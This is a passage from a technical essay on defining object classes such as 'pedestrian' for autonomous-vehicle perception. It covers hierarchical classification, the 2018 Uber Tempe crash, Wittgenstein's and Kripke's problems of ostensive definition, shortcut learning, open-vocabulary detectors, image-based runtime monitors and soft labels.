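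This helped the annotators more than it helped the models. Behley and colleagues excluded "other-structure" and "other-object" from training and scoring because the classes had too few points or their contents were too varied. A model trained this way still has to assign an advertising column to one of its 19 classes, and its score is the same whether it chooses "pole" or "person". "Other-vehicle" was kept, so models can learn it, but a planner given only that label cannot distinguish a parked caravan from a tram.

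People in unusual poses go into the "person" class with everyone else, and there is no "other-human" class. This seems the better design, because someone lying in the road then belongs to a class that the model learns and the planner is designed to handle.

### Reporting a broader class when unsure

A detector that cannot decide between narrow classes can report their superclass, a broader class that contains them all. In 2012 Deng, Krause and colleagues, in *Hedging Your Bets*, worked out how a classifier could choose the level. It first estimates a probability for each of the narrowest classes, which exclude one another. The probability of a broader class is the sum of the probabilities of the narrow classes it contains. For someone astride a bicycle at dusk, the result might be:

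- object: 1.00
  - person: 0.80
    - pedestrian: 0.45
    - cyclist: 0.35
  - animal: 0.05
  - static object: 0.15

Here "person" includes cyclists, unlike in SemanticKITTI. An ordinary classifier would report "pedestrian", even though it gives that class a probability below 0.5. If the developer instead asks for the most specific class with a probability of at least 0.8, the detector reports "person". "Pedestrian" and "cyclist" fall below the threshold, "person" just reaches it, and "object" also qualifies but is less specific.

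This threshold rule was one of the simpler methods that Deng and colleagues used for comparison. Their own method weighs how much a class tells the user against the chance that it is wrong. If there are *N* narrow classes and class *v* contains *n*(*v*) of them, a correct report of *v* earns

*r*(*v*) = log₂ *N* − log₂ *n*(*v*)

which in the example is 2 for "pedestrian", 1 for "person" and 0 for "object". The classifier reports the class with the highest value of

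(*r*(*v*) + λ) *P*(*v*)

where *P*(*v*) is the class's probability and λ is a number, zero or more, that rewards being right at any level. With λ = 0, "pedestrian" scores 0.90 and "person" 0.80, so the classifier takes the risk and reports "pedestrian". Once λ exceeds about 0.29 it reports "person", and above 4 it retreats to "object". The software tries different values of λ on a separate set of images until the average accuracy reaches the level the developer asked for. Deng and colleagues prove that, under conditions that usually hold in practice, no other classifier using the same probabilities gives more correct information at that accuracy.

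The guarantee applies to the average over all objects, so where pedestrians are rare, a classifier could meet it and still report every pedestrian as a static object. The plain threshold applies to each report separately and may be the better choice for a safety requirement. It depends on accurate probabilities, so someone has to check that about 80 percent of the objects to which the detector assigns a 0.8 probability of "person" are people.

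Deng and colleagues tested their method on photographs in 1,000 narrow classes, where an ordinary classifier was right 41.5 percent of the time. At 90 percent accuracy, their classifier named a narrow class for 28 percent of the images, an intermediate class for 55 percent, and only the broadest class, "entity", for the other 17 percent. Present-day classifiers are far more accurate, so these proportions are out of date, but the method works with any classifier that supplies probabilities. Iqbal and Gall (2019) later trained a separate network to choose how broad a class to name, and reported better results than earlier methods.

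In another experiment, Deng and colleagues removed five classes from training, including ambulances and German shepherds. Their classifier often gave objects from these classes a correct broader label, whereas an ordinary classifier can never be right about a class it does not have. This suggests that their approach could also handle new kinds of objects that appear after the system's release, as long as they belong to some useful broader class.

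Superclasses also help with vagueness. If the figures of 0.45 and 0.35 arose because annotators disagreed about people astride bicycles, they would all still accept "person", and the sum reflects that agreement. The developer should therefore put classes that share borderline cases under a common superclass. Deng and colleagues' hierarchies allow a class to have more than one superclass, so "cyclist" could belong both to "person", because cyclists can be hurt, and to "wheeled road user", because they tend to follow the lane.

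A walking delivery robot is harder to classify. If the detector gives it 0.5 for "pedestrian" and 0.5 for "static object", only the broader class "object" reaches the threshold, and the planner then needs a rule for handling an "object".

### Detecting every obstacle

For some purposes, a system may only need to detect the broad category "object". Salay and Czarnecki compare the requirements "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" and "detect obstacles within 10 metres". The obstacle requirement is stronger, since every pedestrian is an obstacle, but they argue that it is also easier to specify. Engineers could meet it with laser scanners, radar and conventional programming, without training a model on examples. In what Salay and Czarnecki call a safety envelope, a programmed obstacle detector runs alongside a learned pedestrian detector. Only the obstacle detector is safety-critical, and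 the pedestrian detector improves the driving within the limits that the obstacle detector sets.

Requiring the car to detect obstacles avoids much of the trouble with "pedestrian", because the car must not hit the woman at the red light or the walking robot, however they are classified. A detector that found every obstacle would also find every pedestrian. But real requirements specify a detection rate, and the few obstacles that the detector is allowed to miss could include every pedestrian in the test. The developer therefore needs a separate rate for people, and testers need a definition of "person" to measure it.

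"Obstacle" also has borderline cases. A car can drive over a carrier bag, a heap of leaves or a thin branch, but not over a brick, and a laser scanner may return much the same shape for the bag as for the brick. If the developer defined an obstacle as anything more than 10 centimetres high, the car would brake for bags, and a driver behind might run into it. The system needs some information about what an object is to determine whether the car can drive over it.

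A car also needs to distinguish pedestrians from other obstacles to know when to yield. It has to wait for a pedestrian at a crossing but not for a litter bin in the same spot, because it would then wait indefinitely. Salay and Czarnecki mention another case, in which the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and needs to know which is a pedestrian.

They also point out that a pedestrian's intentions are unknown, so a planner can allow for sudden movements if an object is classified as a pedestrian. If the pedestrian detector reports a person with low confidence, they suggest falling back on their 8-foot height limit and treating anything shorter as a pedestrian. They consider this unrealistic as a rule for all objects, and they are right, because most parked cars are less than 8 feet tall.

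### Occupancy without classes

Class-free occupancy detection goes further than a broad obstacle class by dropping object classes altogether. The software divides the space around the vehicle into cells, for example cubes with 20-centimetre sides, and estimates whether each one contains something solid. Some systems also estimate how the contents of each cell are moving. A fallen wardrobe or a horse-drawn carriage occupies cells like any other solid object, so designers don't need to have anticipated it. The only remaining distinction is between occupied and free space, which has fairly few borderline cases, such as spray, smoke and tall grass.

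A planner can predict the path of a cell's contents from their current motion, but a child at the kerb and the litter bin beside her are both standing still. A person who starts to run at 3 metres per second covers 6 metres in two seconds, and so does a parked car that pulls out with an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared. A planner with only occupancy data would have to leave 6 metres around everything that might move, so it would drive very slowly along any street with bins and parked cars. If it made no allowance for stationary objects moving, it would eventually hit a child. Classes allow it to pass the bin at normal speed and slow down for the child.

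Occupancy scores can also hide important failures. In one of Behley and colleagues' tasks, software had to fill in the whole scene around the car from laser data, predicting which cells were occupied and by what class. They scored it by intersection over union, the volume occupied in both the prediction and the real scene divided by the volume occupied in either. The best of these early methods scored 50.6 percent for occupancy and 0 for people, whether on foot, on bicycles or on motorcycles. People fill so few cells that missing them hardly changes the total. The scores do not show whether the software marked those cells as free or gave them the wrong class, a difference that is critical when a car is about to drive through them.

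### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle belonging to Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the software made of her:

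| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
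| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's lane |

The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to continue along the lane.

Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the tracking history and treated the woman as a new object. It then had only one position for her, and calculating a velocity takes at least two, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a class lasted long enough for some history to build up, the prediction was still wrong, because the software predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle would follow the lane that she was walking across.

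The software assigned no goal to "other" objects. It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. At 1.5 seconds before impact, when the woman was already partly in the car's lane, the software planned to steer around her as if she were a fixed object. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that was no longer possible. The software then withheld braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do in emergencies, and the car was travelling at 39 miles per hour (63 kilometres per hour) just before it hit her.

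A correct label might not have been enough either. Uber's software did not give pedestrians the goal of crossing a road except near a crosswalk, although its test drivers reported meeting people who crossed elsewhere. It could predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's observed velocity, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB says the system never classified her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. Elsewhere, it says the software could identify pedestrians but did not give them the goal of crossing. The assumption about crosswalks therefore explains the wrong predicted path better than the wrong classification.

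The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than any of this, as the probable cause. She was looking at her phone, and an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. It also found that the company had not adequately managed the risk from its system's known limitations, including those in classifying pedestrians and predicting their movement.

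Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time. But the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that this version contained other changes, so the simulation cannot show that keeping the tracking history would have saved her by itself.

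### What a fallback class must tell the planner

A pedestrian could be among the objects that Uber's software called "other", yet the planner allowed "other" objects less movement than it allowed pedestrians. The less the system knew about the woman, the less careful it was. A developer can rule this out with a condition on her class list. Let *R*(*c*) be the region in which the planner allows for a member of class *c* to be over the next two seconds. Then, for objects with the same position and the same known velocity,

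if class *a* contains class *b*, *R*(*a*) must contain *R*(*b*)

because a report of the broader class leaves open that the object belongs to the narrower one. For "person", the region has to include both the steps a pedestrian might take and the path of a cyclist pulling away. A car that leaves room for both does not have to decide which of them the woman at the red light is.

An object classed as "other" requires a larger region, and the planner must not treat an unknown speed as zero. The most useful way to shrink the region is to keep the object's tracking history regardless of its class. An object that has crossed one lane in the past three seconds is probably about to cross the next, and the planner can predict that without knowing its class. A map also helps if it shows a permanent bin or pillar at the object's location.

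A better hierarchy alone would have helped little in Tempe. The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and no class broad enough to include all three is narrower than "object". If it had switched between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" instead, the superclass "person" would have stayed the same throughout.

An independent safety system could have helped. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off while Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour (16 kilometres per hour) in the other three. Like Salay and Czarnecki's safety envelope, the braking was separate from the main software, but it too had to recognise pedestrians and cyclists.

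Treating every unknown object with caution can cause false alarms. Uber said it delayed emergency braking because false alarms would have caused the car to make extreme manoeuvres for no reason. How many false alarms are worth accepting depends on the consequences of braking and of failing to brake, which a class list does not include.

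## Teaching a class by labelled examples

However a developer arranges her classes, a conventional detector learns them from images that annotators have labelled, not from her written definitions. This resembles ostensive definition, explaining a word by pointing to examples instead of stating conditions. Parents teach children the word "dog" this way before the children could follow a dictionary entry, so the method works on people. Philosophers have found it hard to explain why it works, and some of the difficulties they raised also apply to detectors.

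### What pointing leaves open

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines someone who explains "two" by pointing at two nuts. The learner may conclude that "two" is the name of this group of nuts. Wittgenstein thought a learner can interpret any ostensive definition in several ways. The teacher can prevent one misunderstanding by saying "This *number* is called 'two'", but that helps only a learner who already understands "number".

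Suppose that every pedestrian in a training set is standing or walking, and that nothing else in the images has a human shape. At least two rules then fit all the labels:

| Object | "Person on foot" | "Upright human shape" |
|---|---|---|
| Woman walking (in the training set) | Yes | Yes |
| Parked car (in the training set) | No | No |
| Man crouching to tie his shoelace | Yes | No |
| Mannequin on the pavement outside a shop | No | Yes |

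The developer meant "person on foot", but the labels fit "upright human shape" equally well. More images of the same kind would not help, because every upright pedestrian fits both rules. Both rules would also get a perfect score on a test set drawn at random from the same images.

Real datasets usually contain a few crouching people, but these may be too few to reveal that a detector follows the wrong rule. If 20 of the 10,000 pedestrians in a test set are crouching, a detector that misses those 20 and finds everyone else still finds 99.8 percent. It would pass a requirement to detect 99 percent of pedestrians, unless the developer also required that rate for each pose.

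### Plus, quus and grue

Wittgenstein found the same difficulty in rules. A pupil learns to count up in twos, and the teacher checks his work as far as 1,000. Beyond that the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and believes that he is going on in the same way. Saul Kripke developed this into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and defines a function called "quus":

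*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

A person is asked to add 68 and 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quus, a function that fits every sum she has ever done but gives 5 for this one, so she ought to answer 5. She could reply that she was always disposed to answer 125, but people are also disposed to make mistakes, and a disposition shows only how she would answer, not which answer is correct. She could cite a further rule, such as counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. He concludes that no fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

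Nelson Goodman raised a related problem about prediction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two statements conflict about emeralds not examined before that date. Goodman's answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning people have used it in far more predictions.

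A developer faces both an ordinary problem and a sceptical one, and a simple count separates them. Suppose that she describes every object by four yes-or-no features: whether it is a living person, is upright, is on wheels and is moving. There are 16 combinations of these features. A rule has to say yes or no to each combination, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible rules. If her labelled images include *n* of the combinations,

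2^(16 − *n*)

rules still fit. With three combinations, 8,192 rules remain. Each new combination halves the number, and once she has labelled all 16, only one rule is left. This is the ordinary problem of having too few contrasting examples, and data can cure it.

A fifth feature, in Goodman's style, could be whether the photograph dates from before 2030. The five features give 32 combinations, but nobody can yet label the 16 that date from 2030 or later, so at least 65,536 rules fit however many images she collects. When 2030 arrives, a critic can choose a later date. Kripke's sceptic would not accept even a complete table of labels, because he would ask what she had meant by "upright". No amount of data would settle his doubt, but it applies equally to addition, and accountants add without resolving it. A developer can reasonably leave this doubt to philosophers and work on the ordinary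 problem.

### How far the analogy holds

In some ways a training set is better than pointing. A box shows exactly which part of the image the label applies to. If annotators box every pedestrian, the thousands of unboxed bins, lamp posts and cars also give the detector negative examples, which exclude many wrong rules for what counts as a pedestrian.

A detector trained only on boxes and labels is in some ways worse off than a person who is taught a word by pointing. The person usually knows other words already and can ask what the teacher meant. An annotator who had seen only upright pedestrians would almost certainly still label a crouching man as a pedestrian. A detector trained only on upright pedestrians cannot ask, and may have no reason to treat him as one.

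A detector's outputs do not settle which rule it is supposed to follow. Engineers can run it on a photograph of a mannequin and see what it reports, but they need the developer's intention or her written definition to decide whether the report is wrong. Kripke made a similar point about calculating machines. A machine can break down, and nobody can call an output a breakdown without knowing which function the machine was supposed to compute.

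When the developer labels an image of a mannequin "not a pedestrian", she is teaching the model a decision she has already made. Her definition leaves the walking delivery robot open, so if she gives an image of it the same label, she is making a new decision and should record it as such.

In *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) call the data used to train a perception module "an implicit specification". They want developers to validate that the data are correct and complete, but acknowledge that neither the data nor the requirement behind them is mathematically precise. To check that a training set contains enough crouching pedestrians, someone must already know that crouching people belong to the pedestrian class, so the data cannot be the only specification. Salay and Czarnecki add that even a representative training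 set may contain too few of the cases that matter most for safety, because these are often rare.

### Rules that pass the same test

Researchers call a rule a shortcut if it works on ordinary test data but fails under other conditions where the intended rule would succeed. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives an example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these images: one based on shape, one on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and one on location. A small neural network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the stars and moons to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had relied on location.

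They also describe failures outside such toy problems. Some image classifiers failed to recognise cows on a beach because most of the cows in their training images stood on grass. A model that detected pneumonia in X-rays did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

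D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the rule a model learns from a training set can also depend on chance. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. To test for this, they trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting values, among other things. They also trained 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from a shared starting point. They tested all the copies on ordinary images and on altered ones.

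| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Greatly altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in unusual settings and positions | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. Since the copies had the same data and training procedure, the differences must have come from the random seed. The evidence is weaker for objects in unusual settings, where accuracy varied much less. Pairs of copies gave different answers for 51 percent of those images, compared with 16 percent of ordinary ones, but models that are usually wrong can disagree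 simply by making different mistakes.

Later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on a speech recogniser trained with six different seeds. The six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings like those used in training, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) proposes that medical imaging researchers demand stronger evidence before claiming that one model beats another, because the difference may come from the seeds.

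Two versions of a detector can therefore pass the same acceptance test but treat the crouching man differently. If the developer retrains her detector, she still has to repeat the tests on unusual cases, even when it passes the acceptance test again.

### Shared habits, built-in preferences and contrasts

Kripke, drawing on Wittgenstein, answers the sceptic by looking to the speaker's community instead of a fact inside her head. The community accepts that she means plus if her answers agree with its own often enough, and corrects her when they do not. This works because people who are taught in similar ways tend to handle new cases in similar ways.

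Engineers can correct only the mistakes they find in a detector, and they cannot assume that it will classify new objects as they would. A child who greets a mannequin will soon be corrected, but a detector that mistakes a mannequin for a person may repeat the error in every vehicle of a fleet until someone looks at the recordings.

Every learner prefers some rules to others that fit the examples equally well. Machine learning researchers call these preferences inductive bias, and engineers can influence them. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stars and moons could treat each position in the image differently. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in an image, could not have relied on location in that task.

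But removing one unwanted preference can leave others. Many networks of this kind rely heavily on texture. They classify the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin as an elephant, whereas people generally go by the shape. The experiments with random seeds also show that much of what a network learns depends on chance, even when its design is fixed. Built-in preferences make some rules more likely than others, but the developer cannot rely on them to make the network learn the rule she meant.

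She has the most control over the examples. A contrast example differs from another example in one relevant respect and has a different label because of it. She could separate the two rules for pedestrians by pairing a woman standing outside a shop with a mannequin in the same coat on the same spot. She would also need a crouching person labelled the same as a standing one, to show that posture does not matter. Some of the best contrasts lie close to the boundary, because an example far from it, such as a lorry, would teach the detector very little about where it is. If her definition makes a cyclist a pedestrian whenever a foot is on the ground, she could photograph the same rider at the same junction, once with a foot down and once with both feet on the pedals.

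D'Amour and colleagues describe contrastive tests that work in the same way. The tester makes a controlled change to an input and checks whether the output changes as it should. Geirhos and colleagues report that researchers have reduced networks' reliance on texture by changing the training images to block that shortcut.

Someone has to think of a wrong rule before she can collect contrast examples against it. A written definition helps, because each of its conditions suggests a pair of examples that differ only in that condition. Carelessly chosen contrast examples can create new shortcuts. For example, if all the photographs of crouching people come from one afternoon in a car park, the detector may associate the car park with pedestrians.

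### Classes taken from a text prompt

An open-vocabulary detector does not need its own labelled training set for each class. Someone types a word or phrase, and the detector looks for objects that match. Developers train such systems on huge numbers of images paired with text, much of it from the web. In a common design, one network turns the text into a list of numbers (a vector) and another turns each region of the image into a vector. Training adjusts the networks so that matching pairs point in similar directions. For a text *t* and a region *r*, the detector can then compute

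score(*t*, *r*) = cos(*u*(*t*), *v*(*r*))

where *u* and *v* are the two networks and the cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way. It reports the regions that score above a threshold.

The examples now come from captions that millions of people wrote for their own purposes, which is a little closer to how a child learns a language. The training data probably includes crouching, fallen and costumed people labelled "person", so the rule "upright human shape" is less likely to fit it. But nobody wrote those captions to settle a class boundary. Someone who posts a photograph of a friend waiting astride her bicycle is more likely to mention the trip than to say whether she is a pedestrian. The developer also has less control over which contrasts the examples show, because she did not choose the images.

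Large training sets do not remove shortcuts either. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that large vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, often rely on the background that usually accompanies an object. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models on *SpuriVerse*, a set of 1,364 multiple-choice questions about images that covers 124 types of such misleading association. The best model answered only 37.1 percent correctly. The questions derive from mistakes by an earlier model, GPT-4o, so this result does not show how often models err on everyday images. Further training on artificial examples of misleading associations raised accuracy to 78.4 percent, apparently including on types left out of that training.

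Training on answers alone may be part of the cause. *MVI-Bench* (2025), which pairs normal images with misleading ones, points out that shortcuts are hard to remove when the training data give answers without reasons. A box labelled "pedestrian" also gives no reason why the object counts as one.

### Names, paraphrases and written definitions

If a detector accepts text, the developer could in principle type in her definition. This would work only if the detector responded to what the text means, and the evidence so far is discouraging.

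In *LexiDet-OVD*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) tested four open-vocabulary detectors with different phrases for the same class, such as "bicycle", "bike" and "a photo of a bicycle". They measured accuracy by AP50, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards a detector for finding every object and for ranking correct boxes above false ones. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the annotator's box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The AP50 gap between the best and worst phrase for a class, averaged over 30 classes, ranged from about 5 points for OWLv2, the steadiest detector, to 23–30 points for Grounding DINO, depending on the dataset.

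For Grounding DINO, "person", "car" and "traffic light" were among the five classes with the largest differences on everyday images, all of at least 37 points. In one picture, another detector, OWL-ViT, drew the same box around someone at a food truck for "human" and for "person". Changing only the word from "human" to "person" raised the score from 0.087 to 0.199, so with a threshold of 0.10 only "person" produced a detection.

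The difference between best and worst can depend on one bad phrase. Removing a single phrase reduced Grounding DINO's average difference by up to 15 points on one of the datasets. Merging the results from several phrases helped some detectors but made others slightly worse, and it requires a separate run for each phrase. These results are for names and paraphrases, which are much simpler than a definition with conditions and exceptions. Thakur and Singhal also tested phrases that add a condition, such as "small bicycle", and reported those scores separately. But they counted every bicycle as a correct answer to "small bicycle", so those scores don't measure whether a detector follows the condition.

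Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Roboflow100-VL*, did compare names with written instructions. They collected 100 datasets with 564 classes that are uncommon on the web, such as types of plastic waste, medical findings and moves in volleyball. They then gave two general vision-language models either the class names or annotator instructions describing each class. They also tested Grounding DINO, before and after further training on ten labelled objects per class. Scores are mean average precision, a stricter relative of AP50, over all the datasets:

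| Model and what it received | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL, class names | 5.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, instructions | 7.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL, instructions and example images | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, class names | 13.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructions | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructions and example images | 9.2 |
| Grounding DINO, no further training | 15.7 |
| Grounding DINO, trained on ten examples per class | 33.3 |

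The instructions raised Qwen's score a little and seem to have lowered Gemini's. However, another table in the same paper gives Gemini a score of only 5.6 with class names, and by that figure the instructions made almost no difference. The instructions may also have been poor. GPT-4o drafted them and often relied on the class names instead of the images, although the researchers checked and improved its drafts by hand. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may follow instructions better. Even so, ten examples per class more than doubled Grounding DINO's score, a far larger gain than any model got from the written instructions.

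Robicheaux and colleagues suggest that the general models had learned to expect prompts in a rigid form. Definitions may also cause trouble by naming the things they exclude. Given "A person with a foot on the ground, unless seated on a motor vehicle", a detector that mostly matches words to regions might look for a motor vehicle. *An Iterative Feedback Mechanism for Improving Natural Language Class Descriptions* (2025) cites earlier work in which longer, automatically written descriptions improved accuracy by a modest 1.3 percent, and suggests that shorter descriptions may work better.

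People find it hard to write good prompts as well. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), 16 participants tried to get the detectors Grounding DINO and Detic to find 507 objects of 12 types. They had up to five attempts per object and could describe only the object itself, not its location. Many attempts on unfamiliar objects failed, even though an attempt counted as a success if either detector found the object. These failures are a good reason to show a system what to find, although they could come from the detectors as much as from the descriptions.

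Examples can also help improve a written class definition. *DetPO* (2026) includes a prompt for reducing missed objects, in which a model compares two marked objects, describes what they have in common, and uses the answer to revise the class definition. A developer could read and correct the resulting definition, unlike the numbers inside a trained detector. She would have to check each revision, because a definition that expands to include every missed object may eventually include objects outside the class, such as mannequins.

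### Specifying a condition by reference image

Some engineers have begun to use pictures inside formal specifications. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, describe a monitor that checks a robot's camera images against conditions while the robot operates. An engineer who wants to express "the object is not in the gripper" supplies one or more photographs of that situation. A network trained beforehand turns each photograph into a vector *g*, and each new camera image into a vector *z*. The condition holds if

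min *d*(*z*, *g*) ≤ ε, taken over all reference photographs

where *d* is a distance and ε a threshold. In one example, the threshold was 0.409 and the distances in four successive images were 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The condition failed at the fourth image, when the gripper had grasped the object. Engineers can combine such conditions with "not", "and" and "until", for instance to require that a robot never comes close to a certain scene.

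Teaching a class by labelled examples is a very literal form of ostensive definition, and it has the same old difficulty that an example doesn't show which of its features matter. A photograph of someone lying in the road also shows wet tarmac, dusk and a red coat. The network and the distance measure determine which of these features make a new image similar, and the engineer may not know which ones do. The threshold determines how similar the new image must be to count as a member of the class, and Kapoor and colleagues say that it defines the "boundary of a concept".

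To set the threshold, they needed recordings in which every moment already had a correct answer. One method picks the value that best balances missed cases against false alarms. The other aims to avoid misses. In each recording where the condition holds at some point, it finds the image that meets the condition but lies furthest from the reference. It then sorts these largest distances from *n* recordings and takes the one in position

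*k* = ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉

which, for 40 recordings and α = 0.1, is the 37th smallest. With a probability of at least 90 percent, the monitor will then catch every moment at which the condition holds in a new recording, provided that the new recording comes from the same source as the old ones. A new kind of object or a different city could break that assumption.

In a simulated driving task, the method that aims to avoid misses raised the share of goal-reaching moments the monitor recognised from 83 to 93 percent, but the share of its reports that were correct fell from 87 to 79 percent. On recordings of real robot arms, the monitor was correct 94 percent of the time on average, compared with 57 percent for a small vision-language model. That comparison used only five recordings, and in one of them the monitor got the order of the steps wrong because the steps were too similar for the network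 to distinguish reliably.

The correct answers in the driving task came from an explicit check that the car was within 0.25 units of a given point, so the photograph did not specify the goal by itself. For "a person lying in the road", the engineer would have no coordinate to check, and annotators would have to supply the correct answers. Adding reference photographs without changing the threshold can only widen the condition, because a scene needs to be close to just one of them. To narrow it, she could require a scene to be close to a photograph of a fallen person and not close to one of a pile of coats. The specification would then include contrast examples, and she would still have to decide which contrasts matter.

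## Recording disagreement and degrees of membership in labels

People have to decide what each training image or reference photograph shows, and they sometimes disagree. Most datasets don't record this disagreement, because either one annotator labelled each object or someone took a majority vote. If six of ten annotators label a woman astride her bicycle "pedestrian" and four label her "cyclist", a majority vote gives her the same label as a man walking along the pavement.

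A soft label spreads its weight over several classes, whereas an ordinary, or hard, label gives one class a weight of 1 and the others 0. The simplest way to make a soft label is to weight each class by the share of annotators who chose it, which here gives 0.6 for "pedestrian" and 0.4 for "cyclist".

### How a soft label changes training

Training reduces a loss, and the usual loss for a soft label is the cross-entropy

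loss = −Σ *q*(*c*) log *p*(*c*), summed over all classes *c*

where *q*(*c*) is the weight of class *c* in the label and *p*(*c*) is the probability the model gives it. With a hard label, only the term for the named class remains. The table shows the loss for the woman at the red light, using natural logarithms, for a model that is undecided and for one that is nearly certain.

| Model's output | Loss with the hard label "pedestrian" | Loss with the soft label |
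|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 0.60, cyclist 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Pedestrian 0.95, cyclist 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.23 |

The hard label trains the model to assign high confidence to a case on which the annotators disagreed. The soft label penalises this confidence, and no model can achieve a loss below 0.67 with it.

Single hard labels from different annotators have a similar effect over many images of the same kind, because the model learns how often annotators choose each label. Majority voting distorts those frequencies. If each annotator has a 60 percent chance of choosing "pedestrian" and 11 annotators vote on each image, "pedestrian" wins on about 75 percent of the images. That figure approaches 100 percent as the number of annotators grows, so adding annotators to a majority vote hides more of the disagreement.

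A soft label based on ten answers is also a rough estimate. If six of ten annotators choose "pedestrian", the share of all annotators who would choose it could plausibly be from 31 to 83 percent.

### What soft labels have achieved

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected soft labels for 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cat, deer and truck. They gathered 511,400 answers from 2,571 people, or about 51 answers per image. They trained eight kinds of neural network on these soft labels and on hard labels. With soft labels instead of hard ones, average accuracy rose from 83.5 to 84.5 percent on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4 to 51.4 percent on a set of less similar images, where for example gazelles counted as deer. The average loss against the correct labels improved more,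 from 0.7 to 0.5 on the first set and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the second. The networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

Most of this uncertainty probably came from blur. The images measure 32 by 32 pixels, and Peterson and colleagues chose such small images partly because people seldom disagree about sharp pictures of distinct categories. Their experiment is good evidence that soft labels help when people cannot see an image clearly, but it provides little evidence about categories with vague boundaries.

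Soft labels have so far brought small gains in object detection. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four well-known datasets, including the driving datasets KITTI and Cityscapes. At least 11 annotators assigned each object to a class or answered "can't solve". The researchers then trained two detectors on the soft labels and on matching hard labels. They report that the soft labels consistently made the scores of one detector, RT-DETR, match reality better. On everyday images, the average gap between its scores and how often it was right fell from 3 to 2.4 percent. On Cityscapes, however, one measure of the distance between its scores and the annotators' answers rose from 8.3 to 9.5 percent. For the other detector, YOLOv8, the average gap between scores and how often it was right shrank on only two of the four datasets.

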